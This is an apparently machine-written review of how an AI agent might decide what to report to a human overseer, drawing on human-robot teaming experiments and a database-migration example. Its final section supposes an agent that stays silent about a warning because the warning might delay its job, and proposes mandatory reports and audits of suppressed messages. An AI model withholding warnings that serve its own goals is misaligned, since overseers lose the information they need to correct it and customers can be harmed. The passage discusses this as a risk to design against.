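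Response time can reveal added workload even when people make no mistakes and notice no strain. But a longer time may reflect either confusion or careful reading. In light traffic, correct answers to the non-directive and directive robots took 3.8 seconds on average and wrong ones 3.2, so it is not clear that hurrying people would have helped. The measure can also leave out the slowest responses. Lakhmani found no significant effect of questions on response time, but counted only correct identifications and treated any answer that took more than six seconds as a miss.

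The many reports of "no added workload", such as those from the IMPACT and Autonomous Squad Member experiments and the reviews, therefore show designers only that people did not feel noticeably more burdened. These findings are compatible with the slower responses in the second IMPACT experiment and among the ship navigators.

These results may also reflect how little a small experiment can detect. In the experiment by Wright and colleagues, doubling the traffic did not significantly change the overall NASA-TLX score in either group. Since the questionnaire did not detect twice as many events, its failure to detect one additional message from the robot is weak evidence that the message added no workload. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of the non-directive style, calculated from the published averages, runs from a fall of about 9 points to a rise of about 6. A rise of 6 points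 would be most of the increase Xu and colleagues found when students had to watch two agents at once.

The questionnaire has some value, since it detected the effect of that second agent with only 12 students. Flat ratings are reasonable evidence against a burden so heavy that everyone notices it, but poor evidence that an overseer can read the disclosure and still do her other work as well as before. Most of these ratings also come from experiments in which nobody had to reply.

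### People with less attention to spare

An average can also combine people who benefit from disclosure with people who don't. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants assigned uninhabited vehicles to missions using a simulated decision aid. The aid disclosed none of its reasoning, a medium amount or a large amount. The researchers also measured participants' attention control, which is roughly the ability to focus on what matters and shift attention when necessary.

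More disclosure led people with better attention control to use the aid's advice more accurately, but it did not help people with poorer attention control. The finding concerns accuracy, not workload, but it fits the idea that people need some spare capacity to use an explanation. Reading one leaves some people with less attention for the decision than others.

The experiment by Wright and colleagues hints at something similar. Among the 17 people whose robot had the last word, those who rated their own attentional control lower looked at more points on the screen (a correlation of −0.57). They also tended to report higher workload (−0.45), but that result was not statistically significant. These are two of many correlations in a small group, so on their own they are weak evidence.

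A company could respond by choosing overseers with good attention control, but relying on that would be unwise. The same person probably also gets less from an explanation when she is tired or has five agents to watch. The 2025 experiment compared people with one another, so it did not test this.

### Pilots and automatic handovers

Professional experience might make disclosure easier to handle. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested 24 US Army aviators with an average of about 2,600 flying hours. In a simplified cockpit, each had to respond to warning lights, tune radios, keep a drifting circle on target with a joystick, and manage fuel, all at the same time. An automated system estimated their workload from the combination of tasks in progress, and could take over a task when the estimate was too high and return it when the estimate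 was too low.

The researchers varied two features over four ten-minute sessions. In half of the sessions, a panel showed the estimated workload and the thresholds for taking over, and let the pilot adjust how the system made its decisions. In the other half, the pilot saw only a row of switches. The system also either transferred tasks by itself ("forced") or changed the colour of a switch to suggest a transfer, which the pilot could accept or ignore ("voluntary"). In this table of averages, higher numbers are better except for rated workload:

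| | No panel, forced | No panel, voluntary | Panel, forced | Panel, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated workload, from 0 to 100 | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Warning lights | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Radio | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 |
| Perception of current readings | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Comprehension | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
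| Projection | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel increased workload, and recommend hiding it by default. They base this conclusion on an analysis that combined ten measures, including pupil size, heart rate and task scores. According to their summary, the panel made pilots worse at multitasking, monitoring the warning lights and predicting what would happen next. But their own averages were better with the panel in all three cases, as efficiency, warning-light scores and projection were all higher.

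The discrepancy may come from a mistake in the table or in the interpretation of the combined measure. The analysis first reduced the ten measures to a smaller number of mixtures, and with that method a high score can mean either good or bad performance. Until somebody resolves the discrepancy, the experiment is not good evidence that the panel raised or lowered workload. The NASA-TLX ratings showed no significant effect of the panel (p = 0.77).

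The results for handovers are more consistent. Pilots understood the situation much better when the system suggested a transfer than when it made one itself. Their radio scores were also higher, though this may be partly because they chose to leave that task to the automation. They were worse at reporting current readings, possibly because they had to consider the suggestions. Rated workload was about the same.

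Asking for a decision therefore did much less harm here than in Lakhmani's experiment, and on balance seems to have helped. The request was only a change of colour on a switch, which a pilot could take in at a glance, ignore when busy, and answer with one action. The answer determined which tasks the pilot would do next. A forced transfer avoids the question, but the pilot must then also spend attention working out what has changed.

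### When disclosure saves effort

An agent that discloses nothing can also create work. If the engineer finds the orders table offline without explanation, she may spend three minutes searching the logs to find out whether it has failed. A 15-second message would have saved her most of that time. She may also keep checking that a silent agent is still running.

In the second experiment by Xu and colleagues, rated workload fell from about 42 to 36 when the agents disclosed more, and the proportion of correct decisions rose from about 75% to 82%. Twenty-two undergraduates used the same two kinds of agent with less or more disclosure. With less, the vehicle agent showed only its recommendations, and the ship agent only marked abnormal values. With more, the vehicle agent also showed how it had calculated its scores, and the ship agent analysed the values to help with the diagnosis.

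Although the fuller displays contained more to read, they left students less to work out. Students sometimes received late information that could change the best choice of vehicle, such as news that affected one of the scores. If they could see the calculation, they could adjust it instead of starting again from the formula. By contrast, when a language model writes a paragraph arguing for its own plan, an overseer has to read and evaluate the argument and may still have to do the underlying work herself.

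Two-way disclosure can also save effort, because a person who can ask a question does not have to guess. Wright and colleagues cite a 2014 argument that two-way communication should therefore be less demanding than one-way communication. Neither of the experiments with robots that asked questions supports this, but in both, the human mostly answered questions rather than asking them, and the answers could not affect the outcome.

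The engineer's own disclosure can also reduce her workload. Suppose she spends ten seconds at the start telling the agent that every table the payment page reads must stay online. If the agent would otherwise have asked her about billing, invoices, cards and refunds, at 15 seconds each, she saves 50 seconds and four interruptions. She saves nothing if the agent no longer has the instruction by the afternoon and asks her anyway.

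## Deciding what to disclose and when

Since every message takes some of the engineer's time, the migration agent needs a way to decide which ones to send. The basic rule is to send a message, or ask a question, if

*p* × *G* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the message changes a decision, *G* is the gain from that change, and *c* is the attention the message takes. *G* and *c* have to be in the same unit, such as minutes.

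For example, the agent could ask the engineer whether to copy the tables in a different order. If there is a 10% chance that her answer will save 20 minutes, asking saves 2 minutes on average, which justifies a one-minute interruption. If the chance is only 1%, asking saves 0.2 minutes on average, so the agent should carry on without asking. The break-even point is 5%, since 5% of 20 minutes is one minute.

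These quantities change during the afternoon. An interruption might take five minutes of the engineer's time during a meeting but only one minute just after it. If the agent won't reach the table until four, it can wait until she comes out at three. But if it waits until 3:59, she will have no time to find out what else uses the table, so her answer is less likely to help. The best time is usually the most convenient moment that still lets her act.

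The rule is easier to apply when a disclosure affects an immediate choice than when it improves general understanding. If the agent tells her that it works from the smallest table to the largest, she may do nothing now, but she can foresee that billing will go offline late in the day. Knowing this helps her, but the benefit is hard to express in minutes.

### When the estimates are wrong

The agent has to estimate these numbers, and the rule can give the wrong answer if the estimates are wrong. In the example of the orders table with garbled dates, the row counts match, so the agent puts the chance of a bad copy at 1 in 10,000. Repairing the table would take 1,000 minutes, so the agent values a warning at 0.1 minutes and doesn't send one. But the copy is bad, and a warning could have saved most of that time.

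An agent can report more when it knows its estimate is shaky, but it can't adjust for mistakes it is unaware of, which are the ones an overseer most needs to catch.

Deciding whether to interrupt is harder when the possible loss is large, because the agent has to distinguish between very small probabilities. If the loss would be 1,000 minutes and an interruption takes one minute, interrupting is worthwhile only when the chance of the loss is above 0.1%. The agent should stay silent at 0.05% and speak at 0.5%, but it probably can't tell those two apart. For actions that are irreversible or could cause large losses, a fixed requirement to report is safer than relying on the agent's estimate.

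The engineer can make the same mistake. She assumes the agent already knows that billing must stay online, so she sees almost no chance that telling it would change anything.

Applying the rule to one message at a time can also give the wrong answer. Suppose each of the 300 tables has a 1 in 300 chance of needing to stay online, and taking such a table offline would waste 120 minutes. Asking about any single table would save 0.4 minutes on average, so the agent asks about none of them. But the expected loss over all 300 tables is 120 minutes, and the agent could prevent most of it by asking once whether any table must stay online.

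### A robot that plans its messages

In *Decision-Making for Bidirectional Communication in Sequential Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, Unhelkar, Li and Shah (2020) gave a robot arm a more elaborate version of this calculation. A person and the arm prepared four meals together. The person collected ingredients, made sandwiches and wrapped them, while the arm poured juice. The two couldn't work in the same spot at the same time, so it helped each to know where the other was going.

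The robot could say what it would do next, ask "Where are you going?", or ask the person to make the next sandwich at a particular station. The person could tell the robot only where she was going, whether or not it had asked.

The method needs five inputs from the developer:

- a description of the task, which here included penalties for delay and for collisions
- a list of possible messages
- the cost of sending one
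- a model of how the person chooses her next destination
- a model of how she responds to questions

The researchers based the fourth input on recordings of three people doing the task without messages, then added by hand how likely a person was to go along with a request. They assumed a 90% chance that the person would answer a question.

They made a message cost more if it came soon after another:

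cost = *a* × exp[(1 − *t* / *h*) × ln *b*]

Here *t* is the time since the robot's last message, *h* is how long another message remains especially disruptive, *a* is the minimum cost, and *b* is the ratio of the initial cost to that minimum. The researchers set *h* to 3 seconds, *a* to 1 and *b* to 15. The cost of a second message is therefore 15 points immediately after the first, about 3.9 points after 1.5 seconds, and 1 point from 3 seconds onwards.

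The robot then treats the task as a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a standard way to plan when part of the situation is hidden, in this case the person's next destination. The robot keeps a probability for each possible destination and updates it as she moves or speaks. Every 0.3 seconds, it looks ahead at the likely results of its 13 options, which include movements and messages, and picks the one with the best expected score. An announcement partly commits the robot, because it loses points if it doesn't do what it said.

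Fifteen people worked with this robot, with a silent one, and with one that followed hand-written rules. Under those rules, the robot announced each new activity, asked a question when it gave every destination a probability below 35%, and made a request when it predicted a conflict while the person was at the pantry. It also stayed quiet for three seconds after each message.

| | Silent | Hand-written rules | Planned messages |
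|---|---|---|---|
| Team score (closer to zero is better) | −292.2 | −312.2 | −236.4 |
| Time, in seconds | 95.4 | 98.7 | 88.4 |
| Messages from the robot | 0 | 4.4 | 5.4 |

Planned messages led to significantly better scores than hand-written rules or silence. The differences in time could be due to chance (p = 0.11), and people did not rate the three robots differently. On average, the rule-following robot did worse than the silent one, though that difference could also be due to chance. The planning robot sent one more message than the rule-following one, so its better scores didn't come from sending fewer messages.

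The comparison is slightly biased towards the planning robot. The rule-following robot chose its movements as if it had no messages to send, so part of its disadvantage may come from poor coordination between its messages and its movements. Unhelkar and colleagues also tested only one set of rules, and a better set might have worked better than staying silent.

Their method would be hard to apply to the migration. Both partners could see the whole kitchen, so the robot was uncertain only about the person's intentions. The migration agent can be wrong about the data. It also writes free text, so nobody can list its possible messages in advance. Even with the robot's short list, the researchers found that the penalties became harder to set as they added messages, and the robot sometimes repeated itself.

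### Adjusting disclosure to trust and workload

An agent can also vary how much it shows according to the reader's state. Akash, McMahon and colleagues did this in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020), using a simulated robot that scouted buildings for gunmen. For each building, the participant chose either light armour, which allowed a search in 3 seconds, or heavy armour, which took 7. Participants who met a gunman while wearing light armour received a 20-second penalty. Half of the buildings contained gunmen, and the robot was right 70% of the time.

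The robot had three levels of disclosure. At the lowest level, it reported whether gunmen were present and recommended a type of armour. At the middle level, it added a bar showing how much danger its sensor detected. At the highest, it also showed seven thermal images from inside the building, which participants could judge for themselves.

The researchers fitted a model to data from 196 people. It treats trust and workload as hidden states, each either high or low, and estimates them from whether the person agrees with the robot and how long she takes to respond. It also describes how each level of disclosure tends to change those states. This model is itself a POMDP, and the robot uses it to choose the level for the next building by maximising

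*w* × decision score + (1 − *w*) × response-time score

Both scores are time penalties in seconds, and *w* is the importance of a correct decision relative to a quick one.

The penalties show why the trade-off is close. The published figures imply that a participant who follows every recommendation loses 8 seconds per building on average, one who always wears heavy armour loses 7, and one who always chooses correctly loses 5. The images can therefore save an obedient participant at most 3 seconds per building. But in the model, an average response takes about 0.7 seconds under low workload and 3.0 under high workload, so images that raise a person's workload from low to high cancel most of that saving.

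With equal weights (*w* = 0.5), the robot never showed the images and mostly used the sensor bar. With weights of 0.91 and 0.95, it showed them when the model's estimated probability of high trust was close to 1, to give the person a chance to notice a mistake.

Akash and colleagues tested these policies with two more groups, of 100 and 97 people. Always showing the images gave the best decisions but the slowest responses. The adaptive policies fell between constant low and constant high disclosure on both measures and moved closer to constant high disclosure as *w* increased.

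This gives a designer a way to balance accuracy and speed. It doesn't show that tracking trust and workload was worth the effort, because a robot that showed the images for a random half of the buildings might also have produced intermediate accuracy and speed. A comparison with such a robot would show whether it was.

In the model, "trust" also means little more than agreement. A person in the high-trust state agrees with the robot 98% of the time, and one in the low-trust state disagrees more than 99% of the time. The model doesn't distinguish someone who studies the images and agrees for good reasons from someone who agrees without looking. The researchers also fitted the model to people who saw one level throughout each mission, although the adaptive policies sometimes switched quickly between levels. They acknowledge that the switching itself might affect people.

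### Keeping the useful part of an explanation

Once an agent has decided to send something, it still has to decide how much detail to include. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, treat this as a problem of compression. They look for the explanation that maximises

*I*(*Y*; *Z*) − β × *I*(*X*; *Z*)

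*X* is the full detail, *Y* is what the person needs to predict, and *Z* is the explanation she receives. *I* is *mutual information*, the average number of bits you learn about one thing from knowing another. *I*(*Y*; *Z*) measures how informative the explanation is about what she needs to predict, and *I*(*X*; *Z*) measures its complexity, or how much of the original detail it keeps. β is the penalty for each bit of complexity.

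Suppose the agent is about to take one of eight equally likely tables offline, and payments stop for four of them. The engineer needs to know only whether payments will stop. Two of the four payment tables are in the first half of the alphabet and two are in the second. At a price of 0.5 per bit, the possible messages compare as follows:

| What the message gives | Informativeness, in bits | Complexity, in bits | Score |
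|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the table | 1 | 3 | −0.5 |
| Whether payments will stop | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Which half of the alphabet the table is in | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The message about payments is the best choice because it leaves out only what she doesn't need. If her attention is so scarce that β exceeds 1, it is best to send nothing. This is similar to the basic rule of staying silent when the burden of an interruption outweighs its benefit.

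Sanneman and colleagues tested whether these quantities correspond to what people experience. In one online task, each square of a five-by-five grid had a value, and the explanation grouped the squares into coloured regions. Participants ranked features by value, planned the most rewarding path and rated their workload. A second task used the colours of samples instead of grid positions. To vary complexity and usefulness separately, the researchers made some groupings unhelpful, such as vertical strips that had little to do with the values.

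In place of informativeness they measured *distortion*, the average squared error in predicting the values from the explanation. Each task had 45 participants after exclusions. The correlations were:

| | Grid, random values | Grid, smooth values | Colours, smooth values | Colours, irregular values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion and correct ranking | −0.83 | −0.97 | −0.47 | −0.40 |
| Distortion and quality of path | −0.68 | −0.63 | not significant | not significant |
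| Complexity and workload | 0.53 | 0.23 (not significant) | 0.24 (not significant) | 0.18 (not significant) |

People understood less when an explanation predicted the values badly. The link between complexity and workload was weaker, but it was significant in both tasks when the researchers combined the data and allowed for differences between participants. In the colour task, this distortion didn't reliably affect the paths participants chose. They had to carry information from a colour chart to a separate map, and some found the best path by guessing. So an efficient explanation can still fail if it is shown in the wrong place.

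No agent was running during these tasks and participants had no time limit, so the results concern what to include in a message rather than when to send it. The method also requires the designer to know *Y*. If the agent assumes that the engineer cares only about payments, it will write a short message that looks good but omits a warning about odd dates.

### Explaining once and sharing goals early

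A simpler form of adaptation is to stop repeating reasons. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2022), in *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style*, tested this with 72 people and a simulated rescue robot. Each participant worked with one of four versions:

- The silent robot spoke only when it needed human help.
- The transparent robot also stated what it was doing and what it had found.
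- The explaining robot added reasons, such as searching a whole area because its sensors had a short range.
- The adaptive robot mostly gave each reason once and then dropped it. When less than five minutes remained, it sent only the most important messages.

Each participant did two missions. In one, the person and the robot each rescued four victims at separate drop-off points. In the other, they shared a list of eight victims, and the robot had to ask for help because it couldn't carry critically injured adults or tell boys from girls. Participants could press buttons to tell the robot where they were going and whom they had found, and it changed its plans accordingly.

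People trusted and understood the robot more when it communicated, with no evidence of higher workload. Explanations also led people to leave more of the victims they had found themselves for the robot to rescue. This greater reliance was not overreliance, because the robot made no mistakes about the victims. In the shared mission, only the explaining robot gave people better situation awareness than the silent one. The adaptive robot's failure to do so suggests that a reason can be worth repeating, or that elapsed time is a poor guide to what someone needs to know.

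People also sent more messages when they worked closely with the robot in the shared mission than they did in the divided one, but only if the robot was communicating too. A quiet agent may therefore learn less from its overseer.

Later experiments in the same research programme suggest that the right amount of disclosure depends on how people and agents divide the work. *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026) reports first evidence that acting jointly with an agent helps people calibrate their trust in it. In simulated situations with moral stakes, people preferred being more involved to giving the agent more autonomy, and they took on more moral responsibility when the agent explained the possible consequences. The thesis also describes a firefighting robot that proposes and explains its next destination, then drives there by itself, so the firefighter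 can follow the search without steering every movement.

Research on human teams also suggests which messages to send unasked. In an experiment published in 2016, 13 teams of four people searched virtual rooms for coloured blocks and delivered them, communicating only by choosing messages from menus. The researchers distinguished messages about a person's next goal from updates on what had just happened. In the hardest task, which required six blocks in a mixed order of colours, the five fastest teams sent a higher proportion of messages about goals than the five slowest (p = 0.039).

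This fits the basic rule, though it doesn't prove that the messages made the teams faster, since well-organised people may both work quickly and announce their plans. An engineer who reads "I'm taking invoices offline next" can still change the plan, which she usually can't do after reading "I've finished addresses". It would also help the agent to know what she is about to do, such as restart the server at five.

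### Simpler policies and their failures

Most software agents don't model their overseer's trust or quantify the burden of communicating each bit of information, and they may not need to. A designer can instead use a few fixed disclosure policies, provided someone has considered how each one fails.

Reporting only exceptions requires the fewest messages, but the engineer may take silence for success when the agent has crashed or hasn't noticed a problem. Archibald, Calder and colleagues (2021) address part of this problem in *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming*. The agent programming language they started from dropped a task in the same way whether it had succeeded or failed, so they added four status labels: pending, active, success and failure.

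They also had the agent estimate its progress as the share of steps completed in its current plan. An agent on the third of four steps reports 75%. If that step fails and the agent switches to the second step of a five-step plan, the figure falls to 40%. The overseer can see from the drop that something has happened, even if nobody wrote a warning for it.

To have an agent report exceptions, the designer writes rules that link a belief to a message. For example, a drone with engine trouble sends its coordinates to a human teammate when it believes that it has landed and parked. Archibald and colleagues used software to verify that such rules work in a small model of the drone, but didn't test the design on people. A rule can't help if the agent never forms the belief. If 15 of the 300 tables have copying errors and the agent detects 80% of them, it will report 12 and miss three. A regular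 message such as "180 tables copied, row counts checked, contents not checked" at least shows that the agent is running and what it has and hasn't checked.

Batching reduces the number of interruptions. If each of 12 updates takes 15 seconds to read and the engineer needs 10 seconds to resume her work after each interruption, separate messages take five minutes and one batch takes just over three. But batching also delays updates. An update in an hourly batch waits half an hour on average, and a warning at 15:50 about an outage at 16:00 may arrive after payments have stopped. The agent should therefore send a batch early if it contains a warning about a problem the engineer could still prevent, and put that warning first because she may skim the rest.

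When the agent gives details on request, the human chooses when to see them. This works well for questions she already has, such as why the copy is slow, but she won't ask about a problem she doesn't suspect. The people in the 2003 experiment who misunderstood their robot never asked it anything. A button marked "2 warnings, 14 tables not fully checked" gives her more reason to click than one marked "Details". The agent should also save the underlying records as it works, because an explanation it writes only when she asks may not give the real reason for what it did.

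Finally, the person and the agent can agree on a plan beforehand so that they have less to say during the work. Unhelkar and colleagues point out that the person would have to memorise a complete joint plan and follow it in lockstep with the robot, which is unrealistic and restricts her freedom. Agreeing on a few rules is more practical. For example, the engineer and the agent might agree that every table the payment page reads stays online, and that the agent asks before any outage longer than ten minutes.

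The agreement can go out of date while the engineer and the agent still rely on it. Suppose the agent makes its list in the morning, and at noon a colleague changes the payment page so that it reads another table. The agent will take that table offline without asking, and the engineer will assume that the rule has protected her. The agreement should therefore list the changes that would end it, and the agent should check for them before each risky step.

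Combining these policies can make up for the weaknesses of each. In the migration, the agent could agree on the rules at the start, report exceptions immediately, batch routine progress updates, and keep the details available.

### Who should set the policy

An agent that chooses what to report also chooses what its overseer does not see. This matters more when the two want different things. Suppose a developer has trained the agent to finish jobs quickly, and a warning has a 30% chance of making the engineer postpone the migration until tomorrow. That chance is what makes the warning valuable to her, but it gives an agent that counts postponement as a loss a reason to stay quiet. The gain in the basic rule must therefore be the overseer's gain, and the agent should not define it.

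The policy that Akash and colleagues tested raises a milder form of this problem. When the robot recommended heavy armour, the equal-weight policy chose its disclosure to keep trust high, because participants who wrongly followed that advice lost only four seconds. This was in the participants' interest, given the penalties. But a company could use the same technique when it only wants people to accept its agent's proposals.

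In the experiments described here, researchers or developers set the disclosure policy. They can study many users and test for rare failures, but they don't know that a particular engineer's billing table matters on a particular afternoon. Unhelkar and colleagues used the same settings for every participant, though they acknowledged that people differ.

The overseer knows her own work better, but she shouldn't have complete control either. She notices when an agent sends too many messages and turns some of them off, but she has no reason to complain about too few until something goes wrong. An agent that adjusts only to her complaints will therefore tend to become quieter over time. Customers are affected too, since they lose money if payments stop.

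The organisation responsible for the result could reasonably set a minimum, such as a report before every deletion or customer-facing outage, and after every failure or departure from the agreed plan. A separate program could send these reports whenever the agent issues the relevant command, so that they wouldn't depend on whether the agent thinks they're worth sending. Above that minimum, the engineer could decide how much detail she wants and when the agent may interrupt her. The agent would choose the wording and, within those limits, the timing.

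Somebody should also check what the agent leaves out. The agent could log each message it considered but decided not to send, and the engineer could read ten at random each day. If the agent should have sent her 5% of the messages in a large log, she has a 40% chance of finding at least one of those on the first day (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and 92% within five days. The log won't contain problems that the agent never noticed, so she also needs to inspect a few finished tables herself, including some that the agent reported as successful.
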